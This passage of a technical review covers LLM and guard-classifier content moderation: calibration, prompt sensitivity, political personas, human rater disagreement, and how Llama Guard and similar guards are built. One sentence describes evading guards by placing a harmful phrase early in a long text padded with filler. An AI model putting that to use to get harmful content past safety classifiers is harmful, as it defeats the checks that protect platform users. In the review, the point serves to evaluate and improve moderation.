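| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 12.6% | 8.8% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 16.8% | 10.5% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 19.5% | 8.6% | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 19.7% | 16.6% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 12.7% | 4.0% | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 36.8% | 18.9% | 46.4% | 33.2% |

All six models were overconfident. When a model is overconfident in every band, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that calculation, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B were about 99% confident on average, and so was GPT-4.1 mini, which Hu ran for comparison. With averages that high, a 95% threshold would let at least four fifths of their verdicts through without review.

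Sending the less confident half of each model's verdicts to human reviewers lowered its error rate on the rest, and by more than sending a random half would. The size of the improvement had little to do with expected calibration error (ECE). OLMo-2-7B had the best-calibrated stated confidence of the six models, but it was still wrong on a quarter of the items it was most sure about. A model's overall ECE can also hide poor calibration on one class of items. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged nearly everything.

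For all six models, stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probabilities but worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, probably in part because a ten-point scale produces many ties. Stated confidence can still be poorly calibrated. Selvaganapathy and Nasim concluded that overconfidence made self-reported certainty unreliable in the hate-speech labellers they tested, and Hu's figures of up to 19% for stated confidence are consistent with that. According to Bachar and colleagues, earlier research had also found that stated confidence shifts with the wording of the prompt.

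Preference training, in which a model learns from human rankings of its replies, may be one cause of the poor token probabilities. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that this training may harm their calibration, and that the confidence a trained model states can be more reliable than its token probabilities. Most of the research behind these findings concerns tasks such as answering questions. Hu's results are consistent with them, but all six models had been instruction-tuned, so there is no before-and-after comparison. Refusal training is unlikely to be the only cause, because Selvaganapathy and Nasim also found overconfidence in models with little safety training, and guard classifiers are overconfident even though their developers train them to label content.

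The evidence on reasoning models is thin and mixed. Hu also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had retrained to reason before answering. Its ECE was 10.9%, compared with 36.8% for the original, and its accuracy was 82%, compared with 54%. Adding ECE to accuracy again gives an average confidence of about 90% for the original and 92% for the reasoning version. The reasoning version was therefore about as confident as the original, and it was better calibrated because it was right more often. Bachar and colleagues found that asking ordinary models to reason step by step on moderation tasks "inflated confidence and harmed calibration", though they give no figures.

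### Repairing the scores

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. It divides every label's logit by a number $T$ before converting the logits into probabilities:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities towards an even split. In the worked example, $T$ = 2.35 turns 98% into 84% and 70% into 59%, which cuts the ECE from 13.2% to about 0.2%. The classifier still gets the same 208 of 1,000 verdicts wrong and ranks the verdicts in the same order of confidence, so if the platform could check only a fixed number of posts, it would send the same ones to reviewers. But it can now treat a confidence threshold as an approximate probability that a verdict is correct.

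Hu chose $T$ using a random half of the items and tested it on the other half. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, to between 3.5% and 5.1% for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, where it was still 11.8%. Liu and colleagues chose $T$ on XSTest and applied it to other datasets, with much less success. Average ECE on responses fell for eight of the nine guards, usually by three points or less, but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge. The results probably differ because Hu's two halves were alike and Liu's datasets were not. A platform would need to choose $T$ using labelled examples of its own posts.

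Those examples should also contain violations about as often as the platform does. Suppose a classifier gives some posts a 90% probability of violating the policy, and this is accurate on a test set that is half violations. Among test posts with that score, violations outnumber permitted posts nine to one. On a platform where 1% of posts are violations, permitted posts are 99 times as common, so the ratio becomes 9 to 99 and only about 8% of posts with that score are violations. This assumes that each kind of post otherwise resembles those in the test set. LLaDA-Guard computes its probabilities as if safe and unsafe texts were equally common, so they need the same correction.

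Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. It gives the classifier a blank input, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one label as bias. It then divides each label's probability by the probability that the blank input received:

$$\hat p_i \propto \frac{p_i}{p_i(\text{blank})}$$

The original Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5% probability of being safe. One correction for this bias divides each of the model's probabilities by its blank-prompt value, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. If the model rates a post 60% safe and 40% unsafe, the correction compares 0.60/0.755 with 0.40/0.245, which gives a 67% probability that the post is unsafe. Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can reverse a verdict.

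In tests by Liu and colleagues, contextual calibration lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts for five of six guards, by at most three percentage points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard rates a blank prompt 99.5% safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200. This helps when every prompt is unsafe, and on one set of harmful requests WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, however, its ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. On responses, the method worsened calibration for seven of the nine guards.

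Bachar and colleagues instead trained a second model to predict whether the first model's verdict was right. It used the first model's token probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it had marked the evidence or the policy's definition as inconclusive. They report that this gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than any existing uncertainty measure they compared it with. The second model can change which posts go to reviewers, which temperature scaling can't do, but it needs verdicts that people have already checked.

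### Repeating the same request

A confidence score is also hard to interpret if the verdict changes from one run to the next. Some of this variation is deliberate, because models normally choose each token at random, with probabilities computed from the logits divided by a temperature setting. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most likely token, which should give the same answer every time.

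Verdicts sometimes change between runs even at temperature 0. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) studied models that judge the quality of other models' answers, a task that also produces short verdicts. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of reversed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The remaining reversals probably come from small rounding differences that depend on which other requests the provider's computers are processing at the time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical replies across repeated runs at temperature 0 only 17.6% of the time, although a reply's wording can change without changing its decision.

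Labels from a two-option prompt seem steadier. Hu ran five models three times each, always taking the most likely label, and the standard deviation of each error rate was at most 1.2 points on every dataset. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* reports a smaller check in which several models processed 50 harmful items three times at a temperature of 0.01, and none reversed the meaning of a reply between runs.

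A classifier's error rate can stay the same between runs even when its verdicts on individual posts change. If 20 posts switch from "flag" to "allow" and 20 similar posts switch the other way, the error rate is unchanged, but 40 users get a different result. These switches are most likely on borderline posts, which some tests leave out. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) ran their content-moderation test five times but used only clearly harmful or clearly harmless items.

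### Changing the prompt or the surrounding text

Small changes to the prompt have a much larger effect than repetition. Hu tested four models on three datasets after swapping the letters, so that (B) meant "flag", and separately after rewording the instructions. The table shows the false positive rate and the share of harmful items missed, averaged here over the three datasets.

| Model | Original prompt | Letters swapped | Instructions reworded |
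|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% / 25% | 14% / 20% | 16% / 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% / 6% | 8% / 25% | 32% / 4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6% / 43% | 36% / 12% | 12% / 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% / 7% | 37% / 11% | 62% / 9% |

With the original prompt, Llama-3.1-8B looks extremely strict and OLMo-2-7B very lenient, and Hu presents them as opposite kinds of moderator. When the answer letters (A) and (B) are swapped, their error rates are almost the same, so much of the apparent difference in strictness came from a preference for one letter. Hu notes this bias in Gemma and OLMo but not in Llama, because Llama still made more false positives than misses after the swap. All the calibration results above come from the original prompt, so the same bias probably affects them.

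The position of harmful words in a post can also affect the verdict. Lek and colleagues placed the phrase that made a text harmful at the start, middle or end, and added harmless filler. Several guards were less accurate when the phrase came early in a long text. A user who follows an insult with paragraphs of pleasantries might therefore evade some guards.

Guards can also flag a safe text because of the text around it. In another test by Lek and colleagues, each guard classified 250 safe chatbot responses, once after a safe prompt and once after an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 13 for Llama Guard 4 and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It hardly rose for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and responses. On a social network, a guard with this fault could similarly remove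 a decent reply because it answers a hateful post.

A new version of a model can make an existing threshold unsuitable even if its accuracy stays the same. In Hu's tests, the best $T$ was 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 6.2 for Gemma-2-9B. At those values, a calibrated confidence of 90% corresponds to a raw probability of about 99.7% in OLMo and above 99.999% in Gemma. These are different models, not versions of the same one, but Llama Guard 4 is less well calibrated than Llama Guard 3, which suggests that updates cause the same problem. A platform should recheck its thresholds whenever its model changes, but it may not know that a hosted model has changed if the provider gives no notice.

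### Political personas

Telling a model to adopt a persona can change its verdicts while leaving its accuracy nearly the same. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models answer a 62-question political test as 200,000 invented personas. For each model, they picked 400 personas with extreme scores and had the model classify the same content as each one.

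Llama-3.1-70B classified 10,000 statements, some of them hateful, while playing personas from all four quadrants of the political compass. Its accuracy stayed between 77.9% and 78.9%, but it flagged 31.5% of the statements when playing an authoritarian right-winger and 36.7% when playing a libertarian left-winger, a difference of about 520 statements. A platform that monitored only accuracy would miss this shift in flagging.

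The effect was larger on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled hateful. Civelli and colleagues compared the personas with odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so if left-wing personas flag a share $p_L$ of posts and right-wing personas a share $p_R$, the ratio is

$$OR = \frac{p_L/(1-p_L)}{p_R/(1-p_R)}$$

In left-wing roles, Llama-3.1-70B flagged 69.6% of posts attacking liberals, about 1.4 times the 51.0% it flagged in right-wing roles. The odds ratio is larger, about 2.2, because it compares the odds of flagging a post, which are 2.29 and 1.04. An odds ratio above 1 means that left-wing personas flagged more posts than right-wing ones.

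| Group attacked | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.14 | 1.98 | 2.19 |
| Communists | 2.47 | 1.63 | 1.78 |
| Democrats | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.93 |
| Left-wingers | 2.12 | 1.74 | 2.23 |
| Right-wingers | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Republicans | 1.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Conservatives | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

In the smallest model, left-wing personas flagged more posts regardless of the target. In the two larger models, personas on each side were more likely to flag attacks on their own group. With only three models, it is hard to tell whether size explains the difference. All the posts were hateful, so every unflagged post was a miss, and the experiment can't show whether the personas would also wrongly flag fair criticism of their own side.

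These figures exaggerate what would happen in ordinary use, since no sensible platform would tell its classifier to act as an extremist. But they show that a role in the prompt can affect verdicts like an unwritten part of the policy. Not every model follows its role closely, though. *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025) tested three small models with four political personas in three languages. The models were very confident and leaned strongly towards "offensive" every time, even when given a persona that plays down offensiveness. The earlier comparison of aligned and "uncensored" models also found that models with heavier safety training resisted personas more.

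### Voting over several runs

A classifier can be consistent without being accurate, since a program that flags every post gives the same verdict every time. This limits what a platform can gain from running a classifier several times and taking the majority verdict. If each run has an 80% chance of being right about a particular post, the majority of five independent runs will be right 94% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority will be right only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single run. Voting also can't correct a mistake that the classifier makes on every run.

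Agreement between runs is also a poor measure of confidence. Hu had each model answer five times and ranked the items by how well the answers agreed. Hu then added items one at a time, from highest agreement to lowest, and averaged the error rates measured at each step. For Gemma-2-9B the average was 16.3%, compared with 17.3% expected from a random order and 8.2% from ranking by token probability. Ranking by agreement improved on a random order by less than four percentage points for every model. This is probably because the models are overconfident. A model that gives a wrong label a probability of 99% will choose it in all five runs about 95% of the time.

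Voting is still a reasonable remedy for random reversals, and *The Coin Flip Judge* recommends it even at a temperature of zero. It is more informative when the runs differ in a way that should not affect the verdict. A platform could ask for each verdict twice, with "flag" as option (A) and then as option (B), and send the post to a person if the answers conflict. On one of Hu's datasets, OLMo-2-7B flagged 3% of harmless items with the first order and 73% with the second, so at least 70% of those items would have gone to a reviewer, and the platform would do better to choose another model.

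## Studies of human disagreement and what they imply for ambiguous posts

Researchers usually measure a classifier's accuracy against human labels, but people often give the same post different labels. Suppose ten people label every post in a test set, agreeing unanimously on half the posts and splitting 6 to 4 on the rest. A classifier that always sides with the majority matches all ten people on the unanimous posts and six of the ten on the split ones, so it matches 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80% of the individual labels. No classifier that gives one verdict per post can do better. If a share $q_i$ of raters consider post $i$ a violation, the ceiling for $N$ posts is

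$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(q_i,\, 1-q_i)$$

This ceiling is easy to overlook because most researchers keep only the majority label for each post. Scored against majority labels, the same classifier would be 100% accurate. A second classifier that took the minority's side on every split post would be only 50% accurate, although it would match 70% of the individual labels, ten points fewer than the first. What counts as a correct answer on a split post depends on why the raters disagreed.

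### Why raters disagree

Some raters are careless. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people to rate the safety of chatbot conversations, then discarded the ratings of 19, including people who finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label.

In other cases the instructions are unclear. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, independently labelled political texts using instructions they drew up from 14 published studies. On one task their agreement was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases and relabelled the same texts, agreement rose to 0.64. Some of that gain could come from having seen the texts before. But most of the recent language models they tested also agreed better with the human labels under the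 new instructions, and an earlier round could not have affected the models' labels.

Raters may also read a post the same way and still judge it differently, because their values or experiences differ. In HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, raters labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words they based the label on. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that some raters labelled hateful and others offensive. In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, the two raters had highlighted much the same words. This makes carelessness an unlikely explanation, but the disagreement could come from a vague definition of "hateful" rather than from different values.

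A platform can hire better raters to deal with carelessness and rewrite unclear instructions, but neither will help when people understand the rule and the post and still disagree about how much offence is too much.

### Agreement beyond chance

The share of posts on which two raters agree can be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two moderators label the same 100 posts. Both permit 90 posts, both flag 2, and each flags 4 that the other permits. They agree on 92% of posts, which sounds excellent. But each flags only 6% of posts, and two people who flagged 6% at random would agree 0.06² + 0.94² = 88.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

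$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} \approx 0.29$$

If the moderators had instead both flagged 46 posts, both permitted another 46, and still disagreed on eight, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing the paradox of high agreement and low kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters:

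$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels}}$$

Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement with alpha, and the same paradox appears in one of their tasks. Pairs of the three coders agreed on 90% of texts on average, but alpha was only 0.37, partly because few texts belonged to the category. A low kappa or alpha on a moderation dataset may therefore be due as much to rare violations as to confused raters, and neither statistic can be used to determine why people disagreed.

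### Who considers a post toxic

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested how far raters' beliefs predict their ratings. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words. In another, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. The participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

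In the study with 15 posts, people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs considered the anti-Black posts less offensive ($r$ = −0.51, about a quarter of the variation between raters), and people who believed that hate speech does harm considered them more offensive ($r$ = 0.45). Race mattered less, with Black raters giving these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters 3.59. The evidence is much weaker for posts in African American English. Raters with more racist beliefs rated those posts as more racist, but the correlation was below 0.1, or less than 1% of the variation.

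In a much larger survey, described in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 Americans rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale, with five ratings per comment. All five raters chose the same point for only 15% of comments. That figure exaggerates ordinary disagreement, because the researchers included extra comments of the kinds that had divided people in a pilot, and because "slightly toxic" and "moderately toxic" count as different answers.

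Some groups were stricter than others. With other traits held constant, the odds of rating a comment at least moderately toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants, 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content, and 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important. If a typical participant flagged 30% of comments, an odds ratio of 1.64 would raise that to 41%. People who had seen others targeted were more lenient (odds ratio 0.78), perhaps because they had become used to toxic content.

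Conservatives and liberals barely differed in this survey. Sap and colleagues found that conservatives were more lenient towards anti-Black posts and stricter about swearing, but these tendencies could cancel out on a mixture of comments. A platform might therefore find that two groups of raters flag the same share of posts and wrongly conclude that it makes no difference which group it hires.

People who call a comment toxic do not always want the platform to remove it. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, 30% of participants would not have removed any comment they saw, including some who had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic".

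Similar gaps appear between experts and the public. The 104 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues kept each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They rated 60% of the replies safe and 33% unsafe, and were unsure about 6%. An in-house safety expert's label differed from the raters' majority on 34% of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on only 4%. The experts write the company's guidelines for raters, so part of this gap probably arises because the experts were applying a policy while the raters were giving an opinion.

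### Separating opinions from slips

A person who labels the same comment twice may give two different answers, so not every disagreement reflects a settled difference of opinion. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimated how much disagreement would remain if everyone answered consistently. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would choose most often over many attempts. If people depart from their primary label with probability $f$, then two attempts at a yes-or-no question conflict with probability $r$:

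$$r = 2f(1-f), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

They applied this to the Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million online comments, which includes about 100,000 repeat labels. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters had called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which gives an $f$ of about 0.176. If a share $q$ of the observed labels are "toxic", the estimated share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is

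$$q^* = \frac{q-f}{1-2f}$$

For a comment with a 60–40 split, $q^*$ is 0.424/0.648, or about 65%. Removing the slips makes the majority a little larger, but about a third of raters still disagree with it.

Gordon and colleagues then used these primary labels to score an imaginary perfect classifier, one that always gives the majority label. They used ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic item above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. The classifier's score fell from 1.00 to 0.73. Its recall was 49%, so about half the settled "toxic" judgements were about comments that most raters considered acceptable. Disagreement lowered performance far less on two tasks with clearer answers, where the same kind of classifier was 91% accurate at naming the object in a picture and 99.7% accurate at choosing the right sense of a word.

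A real toxicity classifier dropped from 0.97 to 0.73, almost the same score as the perfect classifier. But its precision was 51%, against 77% for the perfect classifier, so a better model would still wrongly flag fewer comments. Scores above 0.73 are also possible. Another way of estimating people's inconsistency gave 0.81, and a classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who object to them could score higher than one that gives only yes-or-no verdicts.

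### Chat models and the spread of human labels

If a chat model is less certain about posts that people disagree on, a platform could use its confidence to find ambiguous posts. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tested this with GPT-5.4-Nano on 1,000 posts from a hate-speech dataset that preserves every rater's answer. They compared several signals of uncertainty with the spread of the human ratings. For some signals, they ran five copies of the model with different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and had each copy decide whether to remove the post and explain why. The last column of the table gives the probability that a signal ranks a post from the most disputed quarter above another post, where 0.5 is chance.

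| Signal | Correlation with human disagreement | Probability of ranking a disputed post higher |
|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Consistency over ten answers | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Split in the five copies' votes | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Difference between their explanations | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Votes and explanations combined | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Classifier trained on 200 examples of human disagreement | 0.43 | 0.73 |

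The model's stated confidence was the worst of these signals, accounting for only about 7% of the variation in human disagreement. Combining votes with explanations did better when the prompts gave the five copies different priorities, but not when the prompts were identical, which fits the earlier finding that repeating a request adds little.

Even the combined signal would be awkward to use. A platform would save little work by sending reviewers every post on which fewer than four of the five copies agreed, since that was 762 of the 1,000 posts. Wawer and Chudziak suggest prioritizing the 127 posts on which the copies gave similar explanations but different verdicts. On a scale from 0 to 1, human disagreement averaged 0.81 on those posts and 0.73 on the other 635, so the gain from prioritizing them is modest. Wawer and Chudziak also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a conflict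 of values from missing context or careless rating.

Disagreement between different models may be a better guide. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models label the same political texts as three human coders and measured how often two randomly drawn models would differ. On tasks with more reliable human labels, the models differed 7.5% of the time when the coders agreed and 25% of the time when they split. The pattern was nearly the same on tasks with less reliable labels. However, the study used political texts rather than posts that might break a platform's rules, and running 13 models on every post would be expensive.

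The same experiment partly shows whose judgements the models match. On the more reliable tasks, the coders agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. Crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the models did. But all three coders were doctoral students in political science, so the experiment can't show whose judgements a model matches when, for example, the people a post targets disagree with everyone else.

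Sap and colleagues looked for that kind of bias in Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). The difference was not quite significant ($p$ = 0.056), and Perspective is a purpose-built classifier rather than a chat model.

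Some evidence, much of it indirect, suggests that chat models collapse a range of human views into one. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared human and model judgements of emotion and found that models are better at naming the emotion than at reproducing people's uncertainty about it. It also cites Ni and colleagues' finding that models generally struggle to predict human disagreement. Wawer and Chudziak cite an argument by Sorensen and colleagues that training on human preferences narrows the range of views a model expresses. Chat models' overconfidence as labellers also suggests this, since a model that is 99% sure of nearly every label can't be reflecting a 60–40 split among people.

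### What to do with a split post

The usual way to resolve disagreement among raters is to take the majority label, but with only a few raters the majority is partly luck. If 40% of people consider a post a violation, a random panel of five will produce a majority for "violation" 32% of the time. The same people may also be outvoted repeatedly. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) found that a standard toxicity classifier missed individual raters' scores by an average of 0.90 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The average error was 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters.

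A classifier could instead predict what share of people would object to a post. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* compared models trained on majority labels, on the full spread of labels, and on each rater's labels separately. Accuracy on posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive remained a problem for all of them, and only calibration improved. Better calibration is still useful because a platform could, for instance, remove a post when the model predicts that 80% of people would object and add a warning at 50%. But once the platform turns the prediction into a single verdict, the ceiling on accuracy applies again.

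Jury learning makes the choice of raters explicit. Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each person in a dataset would score a new comment. An operator specifies a jury of 12, such as six men and six women, and the software repeatedly fills the seats with matching raters and combines their predicted scores. Modeling each rater reduced the average error in predicting individual scores from 0.90 to 0.61, and from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black raters. A version given only raters' group memberships had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling raters as individuals.

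The make-up of the jury can decide a close case. Suppose a comment counts as toxic when the jury's average score is above 1, and the model predicts a score of 0.6 for each man and 1.6 for each woman. A jury of eight men and four women averages 0.93, so the comment stays up. Replacing one man with a woman raises the average to 1.02, and the comment comes down. The jury software can search for the smallest change in membership that would reverse a verdict, which would also be a good way to spot ambiguous posts.

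In the study, 18 moderators recruited from Discord and Reddit chose juries that were much more diverse than the dataset's raters, who were 74% white. These juries changed 14% of the verdicts. This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. A jury model also predicts people's reactions without using a written policy, so a platform that changed its rules would need new labels.

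One way to handle ambiguous posts is to add a third label, "borderline", and some guard classifiers, including Qwen3Guard, have an intermediate label of this kind. But people seldom say they are unsure. Only 6% of the DICES ratings were "unsure", even though Aroyo and colleagues reported a high level of disagreement. Most people seem confident in their own answer, even when others are equally confident in the opposite one. A borderline label is therefore likely to work better if it comes from comparing several raters or models than from asking one of them. A third label also creates a second boundary for raters to disagree about. HateXplain has "offensive" between "hateful" and "normal", and its raters disagree about where "hateful" begins.

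The classifier's remaining option is to abstain and refer the post to a person. If the classifier in the opening example referred every split post, it would match every rater on the posts it kept, but reviewers would handle half of all posts. The earlier rule for when a review is worthwhile assumed that reviewers are always right, which does not hold for split posts. Two reviewers drawn from the same population would agree about a post with a 6–4 split only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, so the outcome would depend heavily on who reviewed it.

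Human review is more valuable when the reviewer has something the classifier lacked, such as the rest of the conversation, knowledge of a dialect, or the authority to interpret a rule. One post in Wawer and Chudziak's test complained that "these people" were "destroying everything we built". Two of the model's copies would have removed it, at least two would have kept it, and the human raters were also badly split. A reviewer who could see the thread might learn that "these people" meant a political party rather than an ethnic group, which could decide the case under many policies.

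Reviewers can also use posts with split labels to improve the rule. Nakamura and colleagues recommend running several models, having people examine the texts the models disagree on, and rewriting the instructions until rewriting no longer helps. The clearer rule then applies to later posts of the same kind. For posts that remain ambiguous, they suggest reporting a range. If a platform finds 60 clear violations and 30 ambiguous posts in a sample of 1,000, it would report that between 6% and 9% of posts break the rule.

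### Polls of opinion and trained reviewers

Much of this research measures people's opinions, whereas a platform's reviewers are employed to apply a rule. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked people for their own perceptions and gave them no definition of toxicity. A moderator may have to leave up a post they find disgusting, and a rater who dislikes Meta's rule on slurs cannot change it. On this view, disagreement among untrained members of the public is irrelevant to a moderation classifier, and the remedy would be to train reviewers properly and treat any remaining differences as mistakes.

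The objection holds for much of the disagreement. Clearer instructions more than doubled agreement in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, even though the coders had no training and could not discuss difficult cases. A classifier given the policy should therefore follow it, even where most people would prefer a different result.

But training and detailed rules don't remove disagreement. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which expert moderators on a popular Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts, with a kappa of 0.46, and an experiment in which giving raters a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) notes that low agreement on German hate speech is common even under detailed guidelines. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, alpha was only 0.64 even with the clearer instructions.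 A written rule always leaves some cases to judgement, as Meta's does for posts whose intention is unclear, and the reviewer's values can influence those decisions.

Training people is also slow and expensive. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) argues that retraining every annotator after each change to the definitions would cost too much, while a model reads the current version each time. This is a real advantage for prompted classifiers. In the paper's tests, three leading models and three human annotators judged the same conversations against written definitions of harm, and the models were unanimous more often than the people in all three categories. But three models can share a misreading, so their agreement doesn't show that they applied the definition correctly.

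In a fair test of a policy classifier, several trained reviewers would independently label each post under the written rule, and researchers would keep all the labels. The researchers could then report the classifier's accuracy on posts where the reviewers agree. Where the reviewers disagree, they could measure how often the classifier reports low confidence or refers the post to a person.

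## Guard classifiers compared with general chat models

A guard classifier learns from examples that its developer has labelled under the developer's own rules. A platform that uses the classifier doesn't have to collect its own labels, but the classifier may apply the developer's policy rather than the platform's.

### Building Llama Guard

OpenAI's moderation classifier, which Markov and colleagues described in 2022, is the forerunner of today's guard classifiers. It is a GPT model fine-tuned to give a text a probability and a yes-or-no label for each of eleven categories, including hate, harassment, self-harm and graphic violence. Customers can't change the categories.

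Meta's Llama Guard takes its harm categories from the prompt, where an operator can edit them. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) first wrote guidelines for six kinds of harm: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled drugs, self-harm, and other crimes. They then had an internal Llama model answer opening messages from an Anthropic dataset on harmlessness, with a mix of helpful replies and refusals. Meta's red team, which normally probes models for weaknesses, labelled each message and reply as safe or unsafe and named the category. This gave 13,997 labelled pairs.

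The researchers then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on three quarters of the pairs. Each training example contained the categories with their guidelines, a conversation, and the right answer, which was either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by a category code. Llama Guard classifies the user's message and the chatbot's reply separately. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, which is unsafe. To make the model use the list of categories, the researchers sometimes deleted the category that an example violated and changed the example's label to "safe".

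Because the guard's answer always starts with "safe" or "unsafe", the scores of those two tokens give a probability of harm, and the operator can choose the threshold at which to flag an item. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more permitted posts. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025), whose guard works this way, suggests thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Moving between them may change few verdicts, since many guards are more than 90% confident most of the time.

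On Meta's test set, Llama Guard scored 94.5 on the precision-recall measure and OpenAI's classifier scored 76.4. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's classifier was slightly ahead, at 85.6 to 84.7. Llama Guard led by about four points on ToxicChat, which neither company created. Much of its 18-point lead on Meta's test set was therefore probably due to Meta having built both the classifier and the test set.

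### Refusal labels, a middle class and written policies

Rao, Han and colleagues trained a guard to judge whether a prompt or its reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal (*WildGuard*, 2024). The refusal label is necessary because a reply to "How to kill a Python process?" is harmless whether the model answers or refuses. They also tested older guards by counting every reply labeled "safe" as a refusal. Llama Guard 2 had an F1 score of 64 out of 100 with this method, below the 71 from searching for stock phrases. WildGuard scored 93 and GPT-4 scored 98.

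Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has an intermediate label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. According to Wang and Li, switching the 8-billion-parameter version from strict to loose raises its F1 from 69 to 83 on ToxicChat and from 69 to 81 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, but lowers it from 91 to 76 on the Aegis safety dataset. The datasets use different thresholds for harm, so neither mode does well on all three.

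The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives an average F1 of 90.0 over seven sets of English prompts, using whichever mode did better on each set. Using strict mode on every set lowers the average to 86.2. The lower figure is more realistic because a platform has to choose a mode before it knows the right answers. Mistakes in the test labels seem to matter less. When *GuardReasoner* (2025) corrected labels in six prompt benchmarks, Llama Guard 3's average rose only from 68.5 to 69.4.

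OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a free-form policy at the time of use and reasons about it before giving a verdict. This makes it a policy-conditioned classifier as well as a guard. Operators can set how much it reasons.

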